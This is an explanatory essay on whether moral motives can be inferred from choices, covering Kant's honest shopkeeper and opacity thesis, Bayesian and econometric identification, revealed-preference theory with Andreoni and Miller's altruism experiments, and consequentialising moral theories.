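# Inferring Moral Motivation from Observed Choices

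## The honest shopkeeper and the problem of reading motives from choices

Moral motivation is whatever moves someone to do the right thing. People guess at it every day, for instance when they wonder whether a donor cares about the hospital or about the plaque on its wall. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have all tried to work out how accurate such guesses can be. Motives are hard to infer because different ones can lead to the same act. A witness might give the same truthful testimony because lies tend to come out or because lying is wrong.

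The best-known example is Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, from *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who works where trade is heavy and charges everyone, even a child, the same fixed price. His customers are served honestly, but Kant denied that this is enough to show an honest motive, because charging the same price was also in the shopkeeper's interest. Mandle (2023), in *Maxims*, lists three possible motives: affection for his customers, the long-term value of a reputation for honesty, and a commitment to honesty as such. Kant thought affection implausible in this case and attributed the fixed price to self-interest.

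Kant called an act *in conformity with duty* if duty demands it, whatever the agent's reason for doing it, and *from duty* if the agent does it because duty demands it. The philosopher David Velleman sharpens the contrast with two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One wants to attract more customers, while the other would like to shortchange people and holds back only because cheating is forbidden. Customers could not tell the two apart by how they behave at the counter.

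A shopkeeper who is honest from duty and one who is honest from self-interest would act differently in other circumstances. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that when someone acts only from a motive such as happiness, their act matches their duty by accident, and they would have failed to do their duty if circumstances had not aligned the two. So a claim about the shopkeeper's motive is partly a claim about how he would act on other days and with other customers. This may be why Kant thought self-interest was easier to distinguish from duty. He found it much harder to identify the motive when the agent also has a direct liking for the act, as kind people do for helping.

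### Inclination, principle and maxim

An *inclination* is a desire or feeling, such as kindness or greed, that moves an agent to act. Kant wrote of people so sympathetic that they take pleasure in spreading joy, with no thought of vanity or gain, and he treated this pleasure like the desire for honour. He thought both deserve praise when they happen to lead to something good, but neither gives an act moral worth.

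A *principle*, or duty, is a rule that an agent follows because they think the act is obligatory, whatever they want. To isolate this motive, Kant imagined the same sympathetic man so overcome by his own grief that he no longer feels for other people, yet he helps them anyway. Kant thought the man's help had moral worth only then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many readers object to ranking this help above help given from sympathy. One can reject that ranking and still distinguish the two motives.

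Motives also differ in whose good they aim at. A motive is *self-directed* if it aims at the agent's own good and *other-directed* if it aims at someone else's. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Self-directed | Other-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Inclination** | Profit: a merchant charges fairly to keep his customers | Sympathy: a helper enjoys seeing other people content |
| **Principle** | Not wasting one's talents: a gifted person who would rather idle keeps practising, believing that neglect would be wrong | Honesty: a merchant charges fairly because cheating would be wrong |

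Duties to oneself may sound odd to a modern reader. Kant's example is a man in comfortable circumstances who would rather amuse himself than develop his talent. Kant argued that a rational being could not will that everyone live this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds parts of that argument hardly convincing, but the example works as long as the person believes in the duty and acts on that belief.

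A motive can be unselfish without being moral, though the two distinctions are easy to confuse. Suppose someone gives up money for a stranger and an investigator rules out every hidden gain. The explanation then moves from the left column to the right, but the row is still undecided, because the giver may have felt sorry for the stranger or may have thought the gift a duty.

Kant's unit of analysis was the *maxim*, the policy on which an agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general form of a maxim as a resolution to do an act of type A, in circumstances of type C, to bring about an end E. The prudent merchant's maxim might be "I will charge everyone the same, where trade is heavy, to protect my reputation."

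Mandle argues that a maxim must include the agent's incentive as well as the act and its end. Kant used "incentive" to mean the feature of the act that makes it seem worth doing to the agent. Without it, the maxim cannot distinguish a merchant who loves his customers from one who believes in honesty, since both may charge the fair price for its own sake.

This makes maxims suitable for moral judgement but hard to observe. An onlooker sees A and C and must guess the rest. Kant invented his merchant and called him prudent from the start. As Mandle points out, Kant stipulates the maxims in these examples, although he held that nobody ever observes one directly. In a real market, a fixed price would prove neither self-interest nor honesty.

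### Too little data, or the wrong kind

The obvious remedy is to watch the merchant for longer. Whether that could help is a question of *identification*. Econometricians, the economists who develop statistical methods, use this term to ask whether any amount of the same kind of data could single out one explanation. Heckman (2023) quotes a stricter definition from a survey by Arthur Lewbel, under which a model's features are identified when the observable population that generates the data determines them uniquely.

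Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one of small samples. Statistical inference concerns what researchers can learn from a limited sample, while identification concerns what they could learn from an unlimited one. He argues that a larger sample makes the inferences researchers can already draw more precise but doesn't let them draw new kinds. To do that, they need further knowledge of the people under study or data on different features of them.

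Fourteen years later, Manski (2006) gave an everyday illustration in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. An observer watches a person and the person's mirror image move at almost the same moment. Manski says that even innumerable observations like this would not show whether the image causes the person's movement, the image reflects it, or some outside stimulus drives both. To tell, the observer has to know something about optics and human behaviour.

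The merchant's fixed price can't reveal his motive if every candidate motive predicts it equally well. According to Manski's 1992 paper, the only ways to judge between models that fit the same data are to weigh their plausibility or to gather new data where their predictions differ.

### One fair sale, worked through

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much difference the kind of data makes. For a motive M and an observed act A:

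P(M given A) = P(M) × P(A given M) ÷ P(A)

We multiply the starting probability of each motive by how likely the act is given that motive, then divide by P(A) so that the results add up to one.

Three possible motives for the merchant are profit, honesty and self-image. A *self-image motive* is the wish to think well of oneself. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) treats it as separate from altruism and material gain. The paper's evidence includes an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people on what matters to them in a car. Respondents ranked environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom for themselves, but reversed the order for their neighbours. This fits a self-image motive, though some respondents may have judged their neighbours correctly.

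Suppose each of the three motives has a prior probability of one third, and that in a busy market, where word of a swindle travels, a shopkeeper with any of these motives would charge a fair price with probability 0.95. After one fair sale, each motive has weight 1/3 × 0.95, and dividing by the total returns each to one third. After a thousand fair sales, each has weight 1/3 × 0.95^1000, and dividing by the total again gives one third because the common factor cancels.

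In a slightly different market, a merchant might charge a fair price with probability 0.95 if motivated by honesty and 0.90 if motivated by profit. One sale would reveal almost nothing about the motive, but the evidence would add up over many sales. If the merchant were honest, the odds of honesty over profit would typically reach 20 to 1 after about 180 sales. More sales would not help if both motives made a fair price equally likely.

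Now suppose a lone customer comes in who doesn't know what the goods should cost and whom nobody will ask about the price afterwards. A merchant motivated by profit would charge this customer a fair price with a probability of only 0.2, while a merchant motivated by either honesty or self-image would still do so with a probability of 0.95. The three motives start with equal probabilities of one third, which cancel, so the weights are 0.2, 0.95 and 0.95, which add up to 2.10. If the merchant charges the fair price, the probability that the motive is profit falls to 0.2 ÷ 2.10, or about 0.10, and the probabilities of honesty and self-image rise to about 0.45 each.

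| Motive | At the start | After 1,000 fair sales in the busy market | After one fair sale to a lone customer | After a second such sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Self-image | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

A single fair sale when overcharging would have been more profitable nearly rules out profit as the merchant's motive, which a thousand fair sales could not do if honesty was also the most profitable choice. Had the merchant overcharged instead, the probability that profit was the motive would have risen to about 0.89.

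Observing more sales to lone customers cannot help distinguish honesty from self-image. A lone customer removes the merchant's audience, but the merchant still sees his own conduct. Self-image therefore predicts the same conduct as honesty, even though it is a self-directed inclination and sits in the same cell of the first table as profit. The ratio between the probabilities of the two motives stays the same. An observer who began by thinking self-image six times as likely as honesty will still think so after any number of these sales, and an observer who began with the opposite view will keep it.

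Manski would call this *partial identification*, where the data narrow the possibilities to a set but not to a single one. Knowing that the merchant is almost certainly not motivated by money is still useful, especially to the next customer who comes in alone.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.2, which is an assumption about how a profit-seeking merchant behaves when he thinks he is safe. If the shopkeeper suspects that the customer will compare prices next door, the right figure may be 0.9, and a fair sale then leaves the probability of a profit motive at 0.32, almost where it began. Any inference from conduct to motive needs a similar assumption about how motives lead to conduct. This includes inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour the numerical score it is trying to maximise.

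Real merchants also need not have just one motive. In the model that Bénabou and Tirole build, a person chooses how much to contribute to a good cause, a, so as to make the following as large as possible:

(v_a + v_y × y) × a − C(a) + image

Here v_a is how much the person values contributing in itself, v_y is how much they value money, y is the payment for each unit contributed, and C(a) is what the contribution costs them. The image term rises as the act makes the person look more generous and less greedy, to others or to themselves. An observer may know the payment and see the contribution, but the values behind it are private. Someone who cares a lot about the cause and little about image can contribute as much as someone who cares little about the cause and a lot about image.

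Payment makes it harder to infer motives from choices, since it gives greedy people a reason to contribute too. Bénabou and Tirole say that rewards create doubt about the true motive for a good deed. A busy market creates the same doubt about the honest shopkeeper, because honesty is profitable there.

There is disagreement about what follows from this. Sceptics, including Kant, hold that no conduct can prove that someone acted on principle, because hidden self-love may lie behind any act, even one's own. Economists who work with revealed preference, a ranking of options inferred from an agent's choices, reply that they can describe and predict consistent choices without settling the motive. Experimenters look for more situations like the lone customer, in which rival motives predict different acts. Defenders of a process view think that choices alone will sometimes fail to distinguish between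 motives, and that an investigator must also examine the agent's reasoning, its reports about itself and the inner workings that produce the choice.

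## The sceptical view: no conduct proves that someone acted on principle

In the *Groundwork*, Kant wrote that nobody can be certain that a single act came from duty. Someone who makes a great sacrifice for a good cause may search their own mind and find nothing except duty that was strong enough to move them. Even then, Kant thought, they cannot safely conclude that duty did move them, because the real cause may have been a hidden impulse of self-love disguised as duty. People like to credit themselves with noble motives, and he thought that no amount of self-examination fully uncovers the hidden ones.

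Kant still held this view eight years later, when he wrote in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that people sometimes cannot observe even their own maxims. Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, calls this the *Opacity Thesis* and distinguishes two obstacles. One is that introspection cannot reach the ground of a person's maxims at all. The other is self-deception, which Ware considers the greater threat. Self-deception can also mislead people who judge themselves only by their past conduct, because they have an interest in what they conclude.

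Kant did not number the steps of his argument, but it can run like this:

1. A maxim includes an end and an incentive as well as an act. (This is a claim about the nature of motives.)
2. One act can serve many ends, so it fits many maxims. (This is also about the nature of motives.)
3. For any act that duty requires, there is some self-regarding end that the act could have served, even if it is only the agent's good opinion of themselves. (This is about which motives are possible.)
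4. Onlookers see the act and not the end, and agents who look inward may miss the end they were really pursuing. (This is about evidence.)
5. So nobody can be certain that a dutiful act came from duty.

The first three steps would be true even if everyone always acted from duty. They show only that a selfish explanation is possible. The doubt comes from the claim about evidence. If people could reliably detect their own ends, the argument would fail for their own acts, although onlookers would still have to take their word for it.

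Kant did not think any of this weakened morality. He wrote that people owe each other honesty in friendship even if there has never been an honest friend, because the duty does not depend on anyone having fulfilled it.

### How an inclination becomes a motive

If desires were forces, a merchant's greed would pull against his honesty, and the stronger one would win. An observer could then measure his honesty by offering him more and more money to cheat. Suppose he refuses £10 and £100 but gives in at £1,000. On this view, his honesty is worth between £100 and £1,000 to him.

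Kant, by contrast, wrote in *Religion* that an incentive can determine the will only if the person has incorporated it into their maxim, that is, made it a general rule for their conduct. The Kant scholar Henry Allison named this the *Incorporation Thesis* in 1990. Viljanen (2020), in *Kant on Moral Agency*, quotes Allison's explanation that a desire does not by itself give anyone a reason to act. It becomes a reason when the agent adopts a rule of satisfying it, which is the agent's own act and not an effect of the desire. On this view, a merchant who wants a child's coins acts from greed only if he accepts getting them as a good enough reason to overcharge.

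If Allison is right, a person can have a selfish desire without acting on it, so the strength of a desire is poor evidence of the motive. A merchant who badly wants to cheat may still charge the fair price on principle, while one who feels no temptation may charge it because honesty is good for business.

Kant also thought that good and bad people take the same two incentives, the moral law and self-love, into their maxims, and differ in which one they make the condition of the other. A merchant who makes money only as long as he can do so honestly cares about the same two things as one who is honest only as long as it makes him money. In a busy market, their account books would look the same too.

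Self-love can even produce conduct that stays honest when cheating would be profitable. Kant's example is a person who adopts truthfulness as a basic rule because it saves them the anxiety of keeping their lies consistent. A merchant with that rule would charge the fair price even to a lone customer who knows nothing about prices. Self-love here works through a general policy that covers tempting cases too, whereas greed acting simply as a force would probably have led the merchant to cheat. This weakens the inference from the lone customer in the worked example, which relied on the assumption that a merchant motivated by profit would usually cheat when it was safe.

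Someone with such a policy might still abandon it for a big enough bribe, since even peace of mind may have a price. Kant quoted a member of the British Parliament who said that every man has his price, and left his readers to decide whether this was true of them. Offering bribes can only set a lower limit on a person's price. A merchant who turns down £1,000 has shown that his price, if he has one, is higher than that, but no finite number of refusals could show that he has none.

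Scholars disagree about whether Kant held the Incorporation Thesis in this form. McCarty (2008), in *Kant's Incorporation Requirement*, calls Kant's statement of it obscure and argues that most interpreters misunderstand it. One difficulty is Kant's discussion of St Paul's complaint that he does not do what he wants to do. Kant describes someone who has adopted the good into their maxim but finds it weaker than inclination when the time comes to act, which sounds very much like a contest of forces. Allison answered that such a person is self-deceived. McCarty replies that Paul is reproaching himself in that passage, not making excuses.

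Viljanen argues that Kant's sentence covers only the power of choice, and that inclinations can also move people directly. Someone can sincerely adopt a rule of healthy eating and then eat a slice of cake on impulse, without any maxim in favour of eating it. This seems realistic, but it matters less for the merchant, because charging every customer a fixed price is clearly a policy. The sceptic does not need the Incorporation Thesis, since a hidden force could decide a choice unnoticed, just as a hidden end could shape a policy. If the thesis is true, even measuring the forces would not reveal the motive.

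### Certainty and probability

The sceptical argument reaches the modest conclusion that nobody can be *certain* of a dutiful motive, and hardly anything we believe about the world is certain in this sense. Mandle compares maxims to laws of nature. Any finite set of observations fits indefinitely many possible laws, but can still be evidence for one law over another. Similarly, the merchant's maxim implies what he would do in situations that may never arise, so we couldn't determine it from any record of his sales. But Mandle thinks we can become more confident that the merchant acts on a moral maxim if he charges fairly in many different circumstances, especially when he believes his reputation is safe, and if we believe his sincere account of his reasons.

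Kant accepted something similar. In a passage Ware quotes, Kant says that a person who resolves to be better and then behaves better and better over a long period may infer that their disposition has improved, but "only by way of conjecture". Ware points out that it is hard to say whether the period should be a month, two years or half a lifetime, and that someone who reforms in the last week of their life has no time to build up a record. Even a long run of good deeds does not show how the person would cope with a harder test. Kant later suggested looking at the whole life and comparing conduct before and after the change. This helps when the record is short, but someone still has to make the comparison, and if that is the person themselves, self-deception is again possible.

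Observers can therefore still judge which motive is more probable when the rival motives would lead to different conduct. Elsewhere they fall back on what they already believed about people, and Kant expected little of people. He wrote that a cool observer, especially one growing older and shrewder, will sometimes doubt whether there is any true virtue in the world, and that a closer look at people's thoughts always turns up "the dear self". Someone who has watched many merchants cheat when they felt safe has good reason to suspect the next one. But if nobody can observe maxims, nobody can observe that self-love lies behind the honest sales either, so Kant was entitled to say only that it might.

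Halper (2023), in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue*, argues that Kant meant the Opacity Thesis to cover only moral success. In Kant's theory, a person who acts from duty lets a principle from outside the world of experience produce an act within it, and Kant thought humans could never trace that kind of cause. Moral failure does not raise this problem. A merchant who knowingly overcharges a child shows that he was not acting on a principle of honesty, even if we cannot tell whether he was greedy or spiteful. Halper's reading fits most of what Kant wrote, although in *Religion* Kant denied that experience could show with certainty that a man is evil. The reading is safer for single acts than for a person's whole character. Readers who reject Kant's metaphysics lose this reason for thinking that good motives are hidden, but they still have to deal with self-deception.

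Berg (2020), in *Kant on Moral Self-Opacity*, doubts that Kant held the Opacity Thesis. In Kant's theory, someone who acts from duty is conscious that the moral law is determining their will. Berg argues that acting from duty would be unintelligible if people could never know the grounds of their acts. On this reading, Kant worried that self-deception is everywhere but did not conclude that self-knowledge is impossible.

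Halper objects that, as Kant wrote in 1797, the amount of pure moral content in any deed remains hidden from the agent. Halper also finds a gap in Berg's argument, because a person can feel respect for the moral law while acting and yet act for some other reason. A merchant might be thinking sincerely about honesty as he counts out the change, but refrain from cheating because there is an inspector across the street. Halper seems to be right, since having a thought during an act does not make it the cause of the act. Even if Berg were right, only the merchant would know his motive, and his customers would still need a reason to believe him.

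### Is psychological egoism unfalsifiable?

*Psychological egoism* is the theory that everyone always acts, in the end, for their own good. Kant noted that some philosophers in every age have traced all human conduct to more or less refined self-love. He himself made the weaker claim that we can never rule out a selfish motive. Pointing out that a selfish motive could explain an act supports Kant's claim but does not establish egoism.

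Suppose a woman gives money anonymously. An egoist may say that she enjoys giving. If she in fact hated parting with the money, the egoist can say that perhaps she was avoiding guilt, and if she feels no guilt, that perhaps she hopes for a reward in heaven. An egoist who can add a new motive after each counterexample has made egoism unfalsifiable. Her gift then no longer supports egoism, because egoism would have fitted equally well if she had kept the money.

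Observed conduct can count against particular egoistic explanations. If the seller treats the lone customer fairly, that is evidence against the claim that he is honest to protect his reputation. Only the vague claim that he has some selfish motive is consistent with every possible result, and it doesn't help predict what he will do next.

Some people defend egoism by saying that we always do what we want, so we always please ourselves. By that definition, a man who wants his neighbour to have bread is as selfish as a man who wants to take his neighbour's bread, and we would still need a word for the difference between them.

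The egoist also gets no support from the fact that people often feel good after doing the right thing. Ware cites Kant's view in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that a kind of contentment with oneself necessarily accompanies the consciousness of virtue. If so, a person who acted purely from duty would feel it too, so the feeling cannot show that they acted in order to get it.

Hidden motives might also be better than the ones people admit to. According to Ware, Kant's view implies that nobody can act on a covertly virtuous motive, but it is hard to see why not. A merchant may tell his colleagues that honesty is simply good business, and then find that he can't bring himself to cheat a child even when nobody would know. If hidden motives keep us from being certain that anyone is virtuous, they should also keep us from being certain that everyone is selfish.

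Conduct cannot refute Kant's scepticism, but this is less of a fault in his case because he was making a claim about the limits of evidence rather than explaining what people do. A reliable way of detecting hidden motives would prove him wrong.

### The philanthropist without sympathy

Kant's grieving philanthropist, who keeps helping others after his sympathy has gone, seems to be a case that could settle whether conduct can prove that someone acted on principle. If sympathy had been his only reason for helping, we would expect him to have stopped. Kant also describes a man who is cold by temperament, bears his own troubles patiently and expects others to do the same, yet helps them too.

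The change in the grieving man is good evidence that he does not need sympathy to help others. It is weaker evidence of why he helped before. He may have helped from sympathy alone in happier times and discovered his duty only when his sympathy went, or a sense of duty may have been enough all along.

Kant could say that his grieving philanthropist now acts solely from duty because he had stipulated that no inclination moves the man. A neighbour of a real philanthropist would know only that he is in mourning and still brings food to the poor. Grief can numb a man's sympathy but leave his pride intact. He may have thought of himself as generous for thirty years and be unable to bear becoming someone who turns people away. Kant would have denied that help given to preserve this self-image had moral worth, but the poor would receive the same food. Habit or a wish to be distracted from his loss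 could also keep him giving.

Ware uses Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* to show how convincing such a motive can be to the person who has it. Gray spares a girl from a scandal and takes this as proof that he has reformed. Then he sees that the magical portrait displaying the state of his soul has not improved, and decides that he acted from vanity, hypocrisy and curiosity. He had been trying to impress himself, but unlike real people, he had a way to check his motives.

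Whether a man keeps helping after he loses his sympathy is a good test of whether he helped from sympathy, but like a sale to the lone customer, it can't show whether he acts from duty or for his self-image. A better test would be a duty that lowers his opinion of himself. Suppose he finds that he paid for his most celebrated gift with money he owed someone else, and that nobody will know unless he admits it. If he cares mainly about his self-image, he has a reason to stop looking through the accounts. If he confesses and repays the debt, a sceptic can still say that he is proud of his candour. That is possible, but less likely than the self-image explanation was when helping people also let him think well of himself.

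## The revealed-preference view: consistent choice needs no motive behind it

On the revealed-preference view, an economist can ignore the philanthropist's pride and sense of duty and ask only whether his gifts follow a consistent pattern. If they do, the economist can describe them, and often predict the next one, without knowing why he gives.

The revealed-preference view began with a paper Paul Samuelson published in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by preferences or utility, neither of which anyone could observe. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to derive the theory of demand from observable choices alone. His consistency condition was slightly too weak to reproduce the whole theory, but in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker found a stronger one that did. Anyone whose choices meet Houthakker's condition behaves as if they were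 maximising a utility function, and so the work that began as an attempt to remove utility from the theory gave economists better tools for calculating it.

### What counts as consistent

Someone who picks A when they could have had B *directly reveals* a preference for A over B. If they also pick B when they could have had C, they *indirectly* reveal a preference for A over C, and such chains can be of any length. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, set out three axioms that use these ideas:

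- **Weak axiom:** someone who directly reveals a preference for A over B never directly reveals one for B over A.
- **Strong axiom:** someone who reveals a preference for A over B, even indirectly, never directly reveals one for B over A.
- **Generalised axiom (GARP):** someone who reveals a preference for A over B, even indirectly, never chooses B when A would have left them with something to spare.

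GARP is more lenient than the strong axiom because it allows people to like two options equally and switch between them.

Suppose Anna and Ben each divide 60 tokens with a stranger twice, first when giving is cheap and then when it is expensive.

| | Cheap giving: a token is worth 1 point if kept, 2 if given | Expensive giving: a token is worth 2 points if kept, 1 if given | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
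| **Anna** | 50 points for herself, 20 for the stranger | 80 for herself, 20 for the stranger | Yes |
| **Ben** | 50 points for himself, 20 for the stranger | 20 for himself, 50 for the stranger | No |

When giving was expensive, Anna could have had her earlier result of 50 and 20 for 45 tokens, but she chose 80 and 20, revealing that she preferred it. Her earlier choice doesn't contradict this, because 80 and 20 would have cost 90 tokens when giving was cheap, which was more than she had.

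In each decision, Ben could have had the result he chose in the other decision for 45 tokens, with 15 to spare. Each time he turned it down, which breaks all three axioms. Yet Ben may have been following a principle, perhaps that he and the stranger should take turns doing well. Taking turns this way would be expensive, but he is inconsistent only if we treat the two decisions as separate.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that connects this kind of test to utility. If a finite list of choices from budgets like these satisfies GARP, we can give every option a number so that the person always chose an option with the highest number among those they could afford. If the choices violate GARP, no such numbering exists, at least if more of each good always counts as better. Afriat also showed how to construct the numbers from the choices. Any other numbers in the same order would work as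 well, and a short list of choices usually allows different orders too.

### The case for ignoring the mind

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made the boldest case for this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay that had circulated since 2005. They were replying to colleagues who used psychology and brain research to reject standard economic models. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, divide the argument into three claims: that only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory, that two theories implying the same choices are the same theory, and that an economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximising of some quantity.

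On this view, Anna's utility function is only a summary of what she chooses. If 80 and 20 has a higher utility for her than 50 and 20, that means she would choose it when she could have either. She might do so because she enjoys it more, thinks it fairer or is following a habit.

Gul and Pesendorfer support this with a dilemma. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a blog post critical of their essay, quotes it at length. Suppose a psychologist discovers that honest merchants are afraid of feeling guilty, and an economist adds guilt to the theory of pricing. If the new theory predicts different prices, economists can test it by looking at prices. If it predicts the same prices, guilt adds no content to the theory. They write that "the testable implications of a theory are its content". Behind this is the observation that two fields about completely different things cannot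 refute each other, just as a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. A post on Econlib (2006) called this observation perfectly sensible.

The restriction has practical advantages. A wholesaler who supplies the merchant needs to know what he will order, but doesn't need to know his motives. Beck also reports the philosopher Johanna Thoma's argument that economists who leave the mental process unspecified can apply the same theory to agents who decide in very different ways. But Beck thinks a theory of preferences as mental states could be just as general if it defined those states by what they do.

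The dilemma depends on which choices the economist considers. In the blog post's example from finance, share prices swing more than standard models predict, and economists disagree about whether investors' appetite for risk varies or their expectations are irrational. Economists can't tell which from prices alone, because each price depends on both risk appetite and expectations. Surveys of investors' expectations might settle the question, and if the answers also helped to predict prices, someone could make money from them. So the difference between the explanations may have practical consequences even if economists can't detect it in past prices.

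Honesty and profit predict that the merchant will charge the same prices in a busy market, but they predict different prices for a lone customer. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this because a sale to a lone customer is also a choice. But an economist who never thought about motives would have had little reason to look at that sale. Their argument is most convincing for motives that would lead to the same choices in every situation, and it is hard to know in advance which motives those are.

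### Consistent generosity

Andreoni and Miller tested whether real gifts pass the consistency test. They recruited 176 students from economics courses and gave them decisions like Anna's and Ben's, with another, anonymous student as the recipient. Students divided between 40 and 100 tokens, each worth one to four points, and each point was worth ten cents. Most students made eight decisions, and the 34 in the last session made eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid it out, so any decision could cost the student real money.

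Only 18 students broke any of the axioms. For most of them, an infinitesimal change in their choices would have removed every violation of GARP, and Andreoni and Miller counted only three as seriously inconsistent. To check how hard the test was to pass, they also simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. About 78% of these failed on the eight decisions, and about 95% failed on the eleven.

A utility function could therefore have generated almost every student's choices. If s is the student's own payoff and o is the other person's, three simple functions described 76 of the students exactly:

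| What the student did | Utility function | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | s | 40 |
| Gave both people the same payoff | the smaller of s and o | 25 |
| Gave each token to whoever would get more from it | s + o | 11 |

Andreoni and Miller sorted the other 100 by which of these patterns they came closest to, and fitted a more flexible function to each group:

U = (a × s^ρ + (1 − a) × o^ρ)^(1/ρ)

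Here a is the weight on one's own payoff, and a higher ρ means the person is more willing to accept unequal payoffs when the terms favour one side. The estimate of a was 0.76 for the nearly selfish group, 0.65 for those who nearly equalised payoffs and 0.58 for those who nearly maximised the total. Together, the six functions roughly predicted how much people had given in several other experiments.

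Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism is rational, in the economist's sense that a well-behaved utility function can represent it. This result matters because some economists had been tempted to dismiss generosity in the laboratory as irrational. But consistent choices don't show that a person is kind. In a further task, the 34 students in the last session could lower the value of every point, including their own. Eight did, mostly when the other person was due to get far more. Four of those eight were also consistent, once the utility function allowed for a dislike of getting less than the other person.

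The choices do give some evidence of the students' aims. Students with 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept, gave away an average of 14.6 when each token was worth one point to the recipient and 19.4 when it was worth two. This counts against the idea that every giver wanted a fixed amount of *warm glow*, the satisfaction of giving itself, from each token given. At least some of them seem to have cared about how much the other person would get.

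The students' choices don't show why they made them. Of the 25 who always equalised the payoffs, one might have felt for the stranger and been unhappy to get more, another might have thought an equal split was a duty, and a third might have wanted to think of herself as fair. All three would have divided the tokens the same way in every decision, so the same function describes them all. The eleven who maximised the total could have been following a principle of doing the most good, or they could have been economics students who liked to think of themselves as efficient. As with the merchant's fair sales in a busy market, the choices don't change how likely each motive is relative to the others.

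The function also has no term for who is watching. Andreoni and Miller left two well-known experiments out of their comparison because these used a "double-blind" procedure, which seemed to change the situation significantly. People in those experiments gave away 9.2% and 15% of the money on average, compared with 23% in Andreoni and Miller's own study when a token was worth the same to both people. The students' utility functions may therefore describe how generous they are under one particular degree of anonymity. Testing other degrees requires experiments that change the situation or the menu of options.

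### Rewriting a duty as a ranking

Moral philosophers have a similar technique called *consequentialising*. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and many duties seem to conflict with it. Suppose the merchant believes that he must not cheat a customer even if the profit would let him drive two dishonest rivals out of business and so prevent two similar frauds. If all frauds are equally bad, one fraud is better than two, so cheating is the right act under consequentialism.

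In *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), James Dreier suggested that the ranking of outcomes could depend on who is choosing. In the merchant's ranking, an outcome in which he cheats once is worse than one in which other people cheat twice, while in a rival's ranking the rival's own fraud is the worst. Each can then aim at the best outcome in his own ranking, even though neither is allowed to cheat.

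Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) that any remotely plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict on every act. To construct the counterpart, we take whatever the original theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and make it relevant to how good the outcome is instead.

If he is right, a merchant who obeys the duty and a merchant who maximises by the matching ranking would charge the same price in every possible case, so no experiment on their choices could tell them apart, including watching them with lone customers. But the two theories can still differ on why cheating is wrong. On one, it may be wrong because the customer has a right to honest treatment, and on the other because the merchant would bring about a worse outcome, as ranked from his position. This is the difference that matters to someone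 who wants to know the merchant's maxim, and Portmore accepted that theories with the same verdicts can differ in this way.

Campbell Brown set limits to the technique in *Consequentialize This* (2011). He argued that a theory must meet three conditions to count as consequentialist:

- **Agent neutrality:** there is one ranking for everybody. This excludes Dreier's device, although Dreier and Portmore would reply that it defines consequentialism too narrowly.
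- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one available act is always permissible. If a theory implies that a person can be in a situation where everything they could do is wrong, no ranking can reproduce it, because some option always comes top or ties for top.
- **Dominance:** roughly, the verdicts on different sets of options have to fit together into a single ranking, much as choices do under the economists' axioms.

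Ordinary moral opinion may fail the last condition. Many people think that nobody has to lose an arm to save a stranger, so doing nothing and saving the stranger are both permissible. If a third option is to save two strangers by losing the same arm, doing nothing still seems permissible, but losing it to save only one seems wrong. Doing nothing and saving one stranger tie for best in the first case but not in the second, so no fixed ranking fits both.

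A consequentialiser could say that saving one person when one could have saved two is a different outcome from simply saving one. Economists can redescribe options in the same way. Isaac (1997), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, discusses Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small and a medium piece, the guest takes the small one. If the host adds a large piece, the guest takes the medium one and violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. The guest's choices become consistent again if we count the medium piece as a different option when it is the largest on the plate.

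This redescription seems right for the polite guest. If we allow it without limit, however, no choices can be inconsistent, because no option appears twice. No evidence could then refute the claim that people maximise utility, just as no good deed can refute the claim that everyone acts selfishly if we can always suppose another selfish motive. Isaac argues that the idea of maximising has empirical content only if we restrict what people might be maximising. Choosing those restrictions means making assumptions about motives, which economists had hoped to avoid.

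### Sympathy, commitment and welfare

"Rational Fools" (1977), Sen's best-known criticism, distinguishes *sympathy*, where other people's welfare affects one's own, from *commitment*, where a person acts for reasons that do not depend on their own gains and losses. Someone who feels sick at the thought of torture is moved by sympathy, while someone who feels no worse for knowing about it, but thinks it is wrong and tries to stop it, is acting from commitment.

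In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. Asked which he would have taken, the first boy says the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he would have been glad to see his friend with the large one. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it because good manners required it, though he would have made the same choice from either motive.

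In *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical Reason*, Pauer-Studer (2007) quotes the claim that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Economists often treat the option a person chooses as the one that makes them better off. This is roughly true of a student who equalises payoffs because she would be unhappy with more than her share, but it may be false of one who does so from duty and would have been happier with the money.

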